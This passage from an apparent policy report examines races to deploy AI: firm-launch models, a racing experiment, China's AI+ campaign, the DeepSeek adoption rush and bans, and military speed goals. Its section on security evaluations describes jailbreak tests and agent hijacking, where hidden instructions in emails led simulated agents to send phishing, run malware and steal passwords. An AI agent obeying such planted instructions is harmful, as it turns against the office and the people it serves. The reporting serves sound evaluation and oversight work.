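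### Two firms deciding when to launch

Choi and his colleagues analyse several of these effects together. In their model, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch in the first period, or run a beta test (a trial before public release) and decide in the second whether to launch. The beta test may miss a fault, whereas a launch reveals for certain whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that launches a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. The two products' risks may also be correlated, for example if both firms built on similar AI models.

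Choi and colleagues call it a "race to the bottom" when both firms launch in the first period even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did. The simplest case is a beta test that never misses a fault. The firms then learn nothing from an early launch that they wouldn't learn from the test, so if an untested launch loses money on average, their combined profit is highest if both wait. Whether they wait depends on how the expected loss from an untested launch compares with the gain from launching first. That gain is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by the market share above one half that the first firm keeps (assuming profits in both periods count equally).

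If the gain is larger than the loss, each firm launches early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. Between these limits, each firm launches early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Such a race can arise because two firms that launch together split the market, so each bears only half of the first period's expected loss.

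Suppose each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, a failure costs the firm as much as a safe product earns in one period, and the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.5. Under the formula, the expected loss from launching untested is then 10 per cent of a safe product's profit for one period.

| Share the first firm keeps | Gain from getting in first | Result |
|---|---|---|
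| 90 per cent | 0.13 | Both launch early |
| 70 per cent | 0.065 | Each launches early only if it expects the other to |
| 60 per cent | 0.033 | Both wait |

In the middle row, a firm that learned its rival was waiting would wait too, whereas in the two-state example each state rushes even if it knows the other is testing. For states in the firm's position, honest information about each other's plans could be enough to prevent a race, without a treaty that changes the payoffs, but exaggerated reports of a rival's progress could start a race.

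Firms in the model can also be too cautious. When the beta test is poor and the two products are very similar, each firm may hold back and let the other discover the faults, even though their combined profit would be higher if at least one of them launched. In the general version of the model, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from launching too early to holding back too much. At still higher risk, neither launches early, which also maximises their combined profit. A race to the bottom is more likely when the products are more similar, because both are then more likely to be safe and have to compete later.

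Choi and colleagues also ask how much a firm should pay when its product causes harm. With a single firm, they find that liability should be less than the full harm, because the firm doesn't receive all the benefits of its product. Liability should equal the harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, it should pay for half the harm. With two firms, a race can remain even after the government has set liability correctly. They therefore suggest reducing first-mover advantages, for example by supporting open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and say that direct regulation of risky systems may be justified.

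They write that international competition makes such regulation difficult, and that avoiding a global race to the bottom may require the United States and China to cooperate. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their model, which contains no states. Unlike firms, governments do most of their work without competing for customers. If South Korea automates its tax office first, British taxpayers will still file their returns in Britain. The advantages of moving first that Choi and colleagues describe, such as data from users and the cost of switching to another product, go mainly to the companies that supply AI, and matter to states that hope to export it. The military parallel would be a weapon that gives its first owner a lasting advantage.

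Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further damage, and note that an early launch loses its value as an experiment if the firm can't. A government that has closed the telephone line and let its caseworkers go would find it harder to withdraw an AI system without further damage.

### What people did in a race for money

These models assume that everyone calculates correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report an online experiment on how people behave when they race for money. They recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished the experiment, and put them in pairs. Each person played a company competing with the other to develop a technology.

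In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players also earned points that round, 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

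A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent treatment and about 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent treatments. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would help predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing that players behaved differently from their original model.

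The payoffs may explain why a much larger danger made so little difference. In a nine-round game in the 90 per cent treatment, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a 10 per cent chance of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. In terms of the two-state example, R is very large. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

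Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In one of their simpler analyses, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it in the next round. This is similar to a government speeding up after its rival does, but such reactions are hard to find in civilian AI plans.

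The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. In Fernández Domingos and Han's fullest analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these patterns do not establish cause and effect.

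A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payment for Unsafe in every round. No group played alone for comparison, and the prize for winning was the same in all three treatments.

It is also hard to generalize from individuals playing for £2 to governments. A ministry has advisers, laws and months to think, and other people bear much of the harm if it chooses badly, whereas in the experiment the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. The game also gave the entire prize to whoever was ahead at the finish, even by half a step. A civilian ministry deploying a chatbot faces no such winner-take-all contest, but an army may believe it does if it expects the first side with autonomous weapons to win the next war.

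## How does China's AI+ initiative turn national targets into local deployment?

Chinese local officials also compete over AI, but mostly with officials in other cities and provinces who want the same promotions. China's national programme for spreading AI, called AI+ or "AI Plus", relies on that competition. The name stands for AI plus an industry, as in "AI + healthcare", and copies the 2015 Internet+ campaign, which encouraged businesses and local governments to move their services online.

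The main document is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 26 August. These "Opinions" are policy instructions to ministries and provinces. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (including schools, jobs and health care), governance (including city management, government paperwork and policing), and global cooperation.

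The State Council wants AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with all six fields by 2027. It also wants the "penetration rate" of smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by then and 90 per cent by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars, robots and home appliances. By 2035, the State Council wants China to have become a fully "intelligent economy and smart society".

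The State Council names no foreign rival and ties the 2035 goal to the Communist Party's existing deadline for modernising the country. China's stated aims therefore give less evidence of an adoption race than the American Action Plan does. Rivalry may still be part of the motive. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an essay for the German research institute MERICS, that Beijing presents AI both as a global public good and as the ultimate weapon in international competition.

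### Seventy per cent of what?

The State Council does not say how to calculate the penetration rate, so the 70 per cent could be a share of people, households, firms or devices. The list of things to count is also open-ended, because the Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), applies the target to "applications such as" terminals and agents.

Chinese officials have defined such rates before. An earlier set of targets for 5G mobile networks, *5G 应用发展主要指标*, defines one rate as the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population, with a goal of 40 per cent. Another is the share of large industrial firms that use 5G in production or other operations, with a goal of 35 per cent. Anyone with the data could check whether China had met either goal.

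It is unclear what the AI+ target measures, and sources interpret it differently. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reported that 70 per cent of the population is to use AI by 2027, and *China releases AI Plus policy*, from the specialist newsletter Geopolitechs, also took the target to be about people. In Chinese state media, Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025) refers instead to the penetration rate of "AI technology", and Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025) refers to the adoption of AI applications in the six fields. Singer's *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) interprets the 2030 figure as a share of large parts of the economy.

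In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes asking several people, including some Chinese people trained in law or policy, what the percentages referred to. Their answers varied, and most added that the text was unclear. He concludes that the targets are more a symbolic gesture than a real measurement. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also notes that nobody has explained how to measure penetration.

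The text therefore does not support the claim that 70 per cent of Chinese people must use AI. The target does not mention the population, and the State Council does not order the public to use AI. The closest it comes is encouraging everyone to learn AI skills.

The adoption rate depends heavily on the denominator. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, about 43 per cent of a population of 1.4 billion, but that adoption among larger manufacturers was only a little above 30 per cent. If every phone with an AI assistant counts as a smart terminal, China could reach 70 per cent largely through people replacing their old phones, without any factory or government office changing how it works.

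### Safety clauses and permission to fail

The State Council also asks officials to prevent risks from opaque models, false output and biased algorithms, and to set up systems for monitoring AI, warning of danger and responding to emergencies. It calls for stricter management of riskier uses and for AI to enter government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. None of these safety measures has a number or a date, whereas the targets for AI penetration have both.

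The State Council also tells officials to improve the rules for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", in a clause on making applications easier to develop. Chinese officials may be punished for backing projects that fail. Sheehan calls one effect of the Opinions "policy as permission", since they give enterprising officials some political cover to experiment.

This protection could make deployment safer or more dangerous. An official who will not lose her job over a failed pilot can admit that it failed and shut it down, but she can also launch an untested system and call the result an experiment. The State Council does not specify which errors it will tolerate. Traffic software that nobody uses wastes a city's money, but a county chatbot that wrongly tells a widow she cannot get housing support harms someone who never agreed to the experiment.

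### From Beijing to the county office

AI+ works through what Sheehan calls "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials, companies and universities respond with whatever projects they think will please it. This is looser than an American law, which might specify what each agency must do and how much money it gets.

The central ministries responded first. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination, and the NDRC and the National Energy Administration soon published a plan for AI in energy. Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reports a briefing three days after the Opinions came out. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for deployment. Another NDRC official promised sector-specific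 plans, technical standards and government-led investment.

Provinces then set their own targets, and some had started before the Opinions appeared. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Liaoning, in the industrial north-east, planned to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Because this target measures the size of the industry, Liaoning could reach it by selling AI to the rest of China while its own offices and factories used very little.

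City and county officials turn these plans into purchases, pilots and subsidies, which, according to Sheehan, earns them better performance marks and faster promotion. He collected examples after the State Council published a similar national AI plan in 2017. One branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. Under AI+, the State Council wants officials to identify the best local projects and spread them to other places, which gives ambitious mayors another reason to produce visible results.

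AI+ is a form of campaign-style governance, in which China mobilises officials at every level behind one urgent goal for a limited time. The initiative formally runs until 2035, but Sheehan expects a document of this kind to have most of its effect in the first two years or so. An official who wants credit therefore has to launch soon. If he spends six months on testing, he could miss the chance to be among the early successes, and most of the benefit of that testing would go to people who have no say in his promotion.

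In the earlier two-state example, R was the gain from deploying before a rival. For a county official, that gain is mostly a promotion. Two Chinese counties could race each other to deploy AI even if no other country had it, and an American decision to slow down would not change what either official stood to gain.

### How the industry ministry applied AI+ to factories

The plan for manufacturing shows what happens to the national target one level down. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which seven other central bodies co-signed, appeared on 7 January 2026. By 2027 the ministry wants:

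- three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI that have spread widely
- 1,000 "benchmark" firms for others to copy

The ministry encourages local governments to give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of using AI. It also plans national pilot bases where companies can develop solutions for others to copy. It asks large state-owned companies to be the first to adopt AI and to offer their operations as places to try it. To track progress, it intends to create metrics for how widely firms apply AI.

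The plan is easier to check because it replaces an undefined percentage with things officials can count. But a count of 1,000 agents does not show whether they work, or whether anyone still uses them after an inspection. Arcesati suggests that higher productivity per worker would be a better sign of success than the number of robots firms have deployed.

The ministry's advice to companies is more cautious than its targets. It advises firms to decide how they will measure success before choosing a model. On a production line, those measures include how often the system misses faults or raises false alarms. Firms are then advised to test the model in their real production environment, and generally to prefer products already proven in industry. The ministry also recommends starting with management and design work and bringing AI into production in later phases. This advice resembles Acemoglu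 and Lensman's conclusion that adoption should begin where a failure would do the least damage.

A factory that followed this advice would catch many problems before they hurt anyone. However, the ministry sets no acceptable rate of missed faults, and an agent can count towards the 1,000 without passing a trial. A provincial official who needs more agents by the end of 2027 therefore has little reason to ask how the trials went.

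### Waste in earlier campaigns

Sheehan watched the 2015 and 2017 campaigns up close and talked to the entrepreneurs, investors and students involved. He thinks many of the projects were clearly wasteful, and compares them to bridges to nowhere. He also thinks the campaigns sped up both industries, because enough of the projects succeeded. Singer describes the same pattern, in which many initiatives fail, some succeed and the economy grows.

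The best figure in its favour is the rise in Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. This shows that investors responded, but not that they spent the money well. Sheehan also admits that nobody can fully separate a campaign's effect from growth that was already under way.

His account of waste is first-hand, but he does not estimate how much money the campaigns wasted. He and Singer describe state-owned companies and local governments rushing to buy and promote AI after 2017 to show that they were advancing the leadership's priorities, but they do not document falsified statistics. Still, an exaggerated figure is hard to disprove when officials report on their own projects and nobody has defined the target.

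The argument that the successes make up for the failures also works better for some technologies than for others. When an app start-up fails, its investors lose money, but when a hospital installs an unreliable diagnostic tool, patients may be hurt, and another hospital's success does not make up for that. Singer points out that mobile payments and food delivery apps already worked when China spread them in the 2010s, and companies mostly needed money to find customers. A hospital needs months or years to fit AI to its procedures and existing systems and to regulations.

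Local governments also have less money this time. Sheehan cites estimates that government revenue fell from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to 19 per cent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. In September 2025, Sheehan and Singer both doubted that AI+ would achieve what its planners hoped. Sheehan also gives the opposing case, that rich cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen could pay for the early experiments and private companies could then spread whatever worked.

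A shortage of money will probably mean fewer deployments, but the ones that go ahead could be worse. A county that cannot afford two years of development can still download an open-weight model, as many local governments did with DeepSeek's in early 2025, and announce that it has adopted AI, because the visible part of a deployment costs the least.

### The October 2025 rules for government offices

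On 10 October 2025, about six weeks after the AI+ Opinions, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published guidelines for government use of large models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list thirteen suitable uses, including answering the public's questions, drafting documents, helping law enforcement officers with cases and predicting natural disasters.

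The regulators warn departments against "digital formalism". Formalism is the Party's word for work that officials do for show, and the digital kind involves apps and data systems that make an office look modern while adding to its workload. The regulators tell departments not to chase new technology for its own sake, build systems without first reviewing the need for them, or force people to use them. They also refer to two existing sets of rules against formalism, one of them about "formalism at the fingertips", so Beijing had seen officials use technology this way before large models arrived.

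Other provisions deal with safety more directly. AI may play only a supporting role, and the screen must warn users about the model's limitations. Before launch, departments must thoroughly test the model's output, functions and connected data, check for security weaknesses, and fix the problems they find. If a system serves the public, they must also guard against false output. The regulators suggest having a person review answers, filtering output as the model produces it, or comparing answers from several models.

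County governments and those below them should, "in principle", use the computing power and models of the government above them instead of building their own. Cities that rank between province and county must follow their province's requirements. The aim is to avoid duplicated spending and the security risks of many small, separate systems.

Under these rules, a Chinese county that wanted a housing chatbot like the one in the benefits office would normally run it on the province's model. This is likely to help, because a province can more easily afford people who know how to test a model and protect it from attack. But the county would still have to test the chatbot on local cases, and a fault in the shared model would reach every county that uses it.

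The guidelines let the county do less than the regulators intend. Human review is only one of the suggested checks, so an office with few staff could rely on automatic filters. The regulators call the guidelines a "basic reference" and set no date by which an office must comply or switch its system off, whereas OMB set one for high-impact AI in America. They ask departments to collect and act on feedback from users, but they do not give a claimant the right to appeal or to have a person reconsider her case.

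### Is the campaign correcting itself?

The October guidelines look like a correction. Within weeks of the campaign's main document, the NDRC, which coordinates AI+, signed a list of the faults that a campaign tends to produce. Singer and Sheehan had described local governments and state-owned companies hurrying to install DeepSeek's models earlier in 2025, partly for political credit and despite heavy debts. The county rule would stop the most wasteful version of this, in which every county builds its own system.

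But NDRC officials had already said in August that more detailed guidance would follow, so some of the guidelines may have been planned from the start. The NDRC also kept pushing for speed. MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents* (2025) reports that, just before the October holiday, the commission presented plans to increase adoption of these devices and agents. Even in the guidelines, the regulators ask for more funding and encourage departments to explore AI agents, which are harder to keep in a supporting role than a chatbot that only drafts replies.

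The pressure continued in 2026, when the January manufacturing plan added new numerical targets. In March, the government's annual work report called for expanding AI+ and for faster use of smart terminals and agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). It was the first work report to mention agents, according to Li's *China's digital push accelerates* (2026), which also quotes Han Xia, a senior official at the industry ministry, as saying that the agent industry was entering a "strategic window for large-scale application" that year.

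Beijing seems to be correcting how local governments deploy AI while still urging them to deploy it quickly. The guidelines will probably reduce duplicated systems, since a province controls much of the computing power and can refuse to approve a county's separate project. They are less likely to improve testing, because they don't change officials' incentives. A mayor still gains more from launching a chatbot than from delaying it, and the department that wants to launch it also tests it.

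Whether the rules have changed what local offices do depends on enforcement, and we can't judge that from the text of the guidelines or a count of 602 million users. Better evidence would be pre-launch test results, or records of counties that had to withdraw a system because it failed those tests. It would also help to know whether any official has been promoted after shelving a chatbot that gave wrong answers.

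## What did the rapid adoption and the foreign bans of DeepSeek show?

Many Chinese local governments were rushing to adopt AI before the State Council published its AI+ targets. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, seven months before those targets. R1 performed almost as well as the best American models of the time and cost much less to use. DeepSeek published the model's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone could run R1 on their own computers. Within three weeks, Chinese officials were installing R1 in government offices, and several foreign governments had begun to restrict DeepSeek's app.

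### From one district to 72 governments

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was one of the first local governments to adopt DeepSeek. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported on 10 February that officials there had put R1 on the district government's network and opened it to every department. They had already launched 34 AI applications on Chinese models since 2024.

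Shenzhen's city government installed R1 on its own cloud on 10 February and trained staff to use it three days later, according to Pandaily's *Chinese City Shenzhen Introduced “AI Civil Servants”*. The city launched R1 services for all its agencies on 16 February, as Shenzhen Government Online's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) reports.

Futian, another Shenzhen district, announced 70 "AI employees" that same weekend. These programs run on R1 and process documents, review investment projects and assign tasks. A district official says each program has a human supervisor who is accountable for everything it does (Wang, *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, 2025). The district also issued rules for government use of AI, which Global Times calls the first in China (*Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees*, 2025).

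The Communist Party secretary of Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, called on all officials to master models such as DeepSeek's. By 17 February, at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek in government services, according to *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025). By early March, the Chinese think tank Zhiding had counted 72 provincial and city governments using DeepSeek, a figure cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025).

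The officials mostly compared themselves with other Chinese officials. Longgang was the first government body in Shenzhen to deploy R1, and Shenzhen was the first city in Guangdong province. Shenzhen Government Online elsewhere called it the first in the country to announce a deployment. Rivalry with the United States may have added to the enthusiasm, since Beijing hailed DeepSeek as a success despite Western sanctions. But the central government had not announced that it would use DeepSeek itself, and local officials advertised being ahead of other cities.

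### What the announcements leave out

Zhiding described the 72 governments as having "fully deployed" DeepSeek, but their deployments differed widely. Thome reports that Guiyang used it for a chatbot, a public hotline and dispatching emergency services, and that an official there said it could help save lives by recommending first aid. Beijing's city government used it to advise people registering a company. A count of governments doesn't distinguish between these uses, although bad first-aid advice could kill someone and bad advice about registering a company usually wastes only a few hours.

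Some announcements were only about training. Zhengzhou's finance bureau held a session where staff practised with DeepSeek and discussed how it might help with budgets and audits. According to *AI 赋能财政管理提质增效* (侯 and 符, 2025), the bureau still described using it for financial work as a next step.

The figures on performance are hard to interpret too. Guangzhou's government said that its upgraded hotline had cut the average wait by 43 per cent and sent 97 per cent of calls to the right department. The government credited DeepSeek "and other new technologies", so R1's contribution is unclear. The 97 per cent figure also covers only routing, and a caller who reached the right department could still get a wrong answer.

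Futian's spokeswoman said that writing a government circular now took minutes instead of five days, that the programs formatted documents with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and that error rates were below 5 per cent. The last two figures may be the same measurement stated twice. A correctly formatted circular can still misstate the rules on housing support. Pandaily, however, applies the five-day figure to "personalized customization", so it isn't clear what became faster.

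Thome found no widespread reports of AI causing outages or failures in these services by late March 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the systems were only a few weeks old. An outage is also much easier to notice than a wrong answer that a claimant believes.

### DeepSeek in the top 100 hospitals

The most systematic evidence comes from hospitals. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals in May 2025 and again in June. They counted hospitals that said they had deployed DeepSeek, but not those that were only planning to or training staff. They also searched two research databases for studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases, and found 27.

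They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first was on 10 February, three weeks after R1's release, and a month later there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. Hospitals could describe several uses for one deployment. The most common uses were helping to diagnose patients (60 per cent of deployments), writing clinical records (50 per cent), arranging appointments (48 per cent) and recommending treatment or medication (40 per cent).

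Only 21 of the 58 disclosures clearly indicated that the hospital had assessed the system before deploying it. Thirteen gave results, and none explained the test data or method. Five mentioned any risks. The hospitals that gave accuracy figures generally reported better results than researchers did:

| Task | Accuracy that hospitals reported | Accuracy in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90 to 100 per cent | 62 to 89 per cent against a known answer; 76 to 93 per cent when clinicians judged |
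| Treatment and medication | 85 to 95 per cent | 64 to 87 per cent |

This gap does not prove that hospitals exaggerated. None of the studies tested a hospital's own system, and a hospital may have adapted the model to its work or chosen easier cases. The studies were also small. Half used 21 cases or fewer, and one extra mistake in 21 cases lowers accuracy by almost five percentage points. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the hospitals published no methods.

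The timing of the studies is more damaging, because only two of the 27 had appeared before April, when most of the deployments were already running. The early hospitals therefore had almost no published research on how DeepSeek handled clinical cases, and had to rely on their own tests or do without. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some hospitals may have tested it without saying so, but believe that most did not have time for a thorough assessment. They also point out that a deployed system may get little use, and that nobody has measured the effect on patients.

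Jiang and colleagues attribute the speed of adoption to DeepSeek's low price, its open weights and a fear of looking technologically backward, which they say social media intensified. They did not test these explanations. If the last one is right, hospitals were competing for reputation, much like the mayors who benefit from a visible launch in an AI+ campaign. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that global competition could make the problem worse, but they give no evidence that competition caused it.

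In February 2025 the province of Hunan banned hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions, according to The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China’s DeepSeek craze*. The ban restricted this use of AI regardless of which company made it or where the data went. Doctors could presumably still read an AI's suggestion and write the prescription themselves, so the ban's value depends on how carefully they check. That spring, China's internet regulator also began a three-month campaign against several kinds of AI misuse, including products that gave unauthorised medical advice.

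### What other governments restricted

News reports often grouped the foreign restrictions together as bans, but they differed in scope and legal basis.

| Government | When (2025) | What it restricted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | End of January | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | EU data protection law |
| Taiwan | Around the start of February | Use in government agencies and critical infrastructure | Information security rules |
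| Australia | Early February | DeepSeek products on federal government systems and devices | Security rules that bind federal agencies |
| South Korea | February | Use in several ministries; new downloads of the app | Security policy; privacy law |
| US agencies, including the Navy and NASA | From late January | Use by their staff | Internal security policy |
| US states, including Tennessee and Texas | From late January | Use on state devices | State control of its own devices and networks |

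Italy's data protection authority acted against the company, so an Italian firm could still download R1 and run it. South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the app but let existing users keep it, then allowed downloads again in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Most of the American restrictions needed no new law, because an agency can decide what its employees install. The Navy cited "security and ethical" grounds, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

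The main worry was the security of users' data. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Security researchers had also found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of sensitive data, including chat histories.

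### The app and the weights

These data worries apply to DeepSeek's app and online service, but much less to the weights. A claimant's letter that a caseworker pastes into the app goes to DeepSeek's servers, but it can stay on her office's own server if the office downloads the weights and runs them there. At least 37 of the 58 Chinese hospital deployments were private in this way.

However, running the model locally does not correct any errors in its answers, such as a misstatement of the rules on foreign pensions. The office also becomes responsible for filtering harmful output and protecting the server.

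DeepSeek most likely applies some of its political censorship in its online service, and some of it is in the model's weights. The *Brief analysis* reported that the censorship seemed to disappear when people ran R1 locally. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek's own version of R1 answered differently from the mostly Western models used for comparison, while a version that Amazon hosted did not. But American government evaluators who ran the weights themselves found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models did.

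Tennessee extended its ban to tools that other companies build on DeepSeek's models. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) argues that a trusted supplier might send state data to China without the state knowing. This risk justifies questioning suppliers, but it is a weaker reason to ban a tool that runs entirely on the state's own servers. The stronger objection to such a tool would be how the model behaves.

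### What the security evaluations found

Tennessee's assessment is an official document, but it relies on news reports and research by security companies. Its most striking figure comes from Cisco, the American network company, which tested models by jailbreaking them, or wording harmful requests to get round their safety training. R1 blocked none of the requests, but by Cisco's own figures OpenAI's GPT-4o let through 86 per cent and Google's Gemini 64 per cent. Tennessee and CSIS both swapped the shares that these two models let through with the shares they blocked, which made the American models look much safer than they were.

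In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

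CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

CAISI had a political reason to publish. The Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to want outside replication, but Chinese-language testing had pointed in the same direction in February. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models explaining how to practise age discrimination, and V3 suggesting bribes as a way to approach officials. An older Chinese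 model, Qwen1.5, correctly answered two multiple-choice questions that V3 got wrong. These are selected bad cases, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

The jailbreaking figures matter less to a benefits office than they first appear, because few claimants will ask a housing chatbot to write malware. Hijacking is more relevant once an office lets AI read incoming mail and act on it. Neither test measures whether the chatbot gives claimants, such as a widow with part-time wages, the right answer, so the office would have to test that on its own cases.

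### Who tested before acting?

Neither the governments that adopted DeepSeek nor those that banned it did much public testing first. Shenzhen's government said that it had rigorously tested R1 and that human staff would remain available around the clock, but Thome reports no test results. The city launched R1 for all agencies only six days after installing it on its cloud, although staff may have begun testing it elsewhere. Tennessee blocked DeepSeek on 30 January, the day after its advisory council discussed the matter, but did not begin its assessment until 15 February.

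Those two decisions carry very different risks. If Tennessee was wrong to block DeepSeek, its employees lost a tool that had been available for ten days and the state could quickly restore access, whereas a hospital that is wrong about a diagnostic tool may harm patients before anyone notices. It was therefore reasonable for a government with doubts about where its data would go to block first and test later.

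Reliability had little to do with the bans. Tennessee mentions that DeepSeek gave more inaccurate answers than its competitors and that such errors could cost the state money, but it bases its recommendation on cybersecurity, extremist or harmful content, and chemical and biological risks. An agency could comply with any of the American bans by switching to an American chatbot, without checking whether its answers were accurate. Fear of China slowed the adoption of DeepSeek but probably did little to slow the adoption of AI overall, since by August 2025 the US government was offering its agencies ChatGPT for a dollar.

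### What had changed by late 2026

The bans did not stop DeepSeek's weights from spreading. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, though a download does not show that anyone used the model for real work.

The models also changed. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation covered capability and cost, not whether DeepSeek had fixed the vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaking.

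Another Chinese company has since made progress in resisting hijacking. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against that open-weight model, although it resisted attacks less well than closed American models when CAISI searched automatically for new ones. The 2025 results therefore do not describe every Chinese model. But whoever runs an open-weight model can still remove its safeguards, and an office that installed R1 in February 2025 does not get a safer model until it replaces R1.

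Chinese offices have given AI more to do. In March 2026 Futian launched a second version of its AI employees using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency*, Chen (2026) writes that the agent can break up tasks, schedule work and make decisions autonomously. That seems hard to reconcile with the October 2025 guidelines, which limit AI to a supporting role. If someone hijacks a program that only drafts circulars, a supervisor can catch the bad draft, but a hijacked agent may act before a supervisor can intervene. Futian's agent runs on a government network with existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. This security should help keep intruders out, but it offers less protection against instructions hidden in a document the agent is supposed to read.

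## What happens to military testing when speed of deployment becomes the goal?

The American armed forces have made speed an official goal for AI more openly than any civilian agency has. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He describes military AI as a race, writes that "speed wins", and tells the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He mentions adversaries and "the enemy" but names no country.

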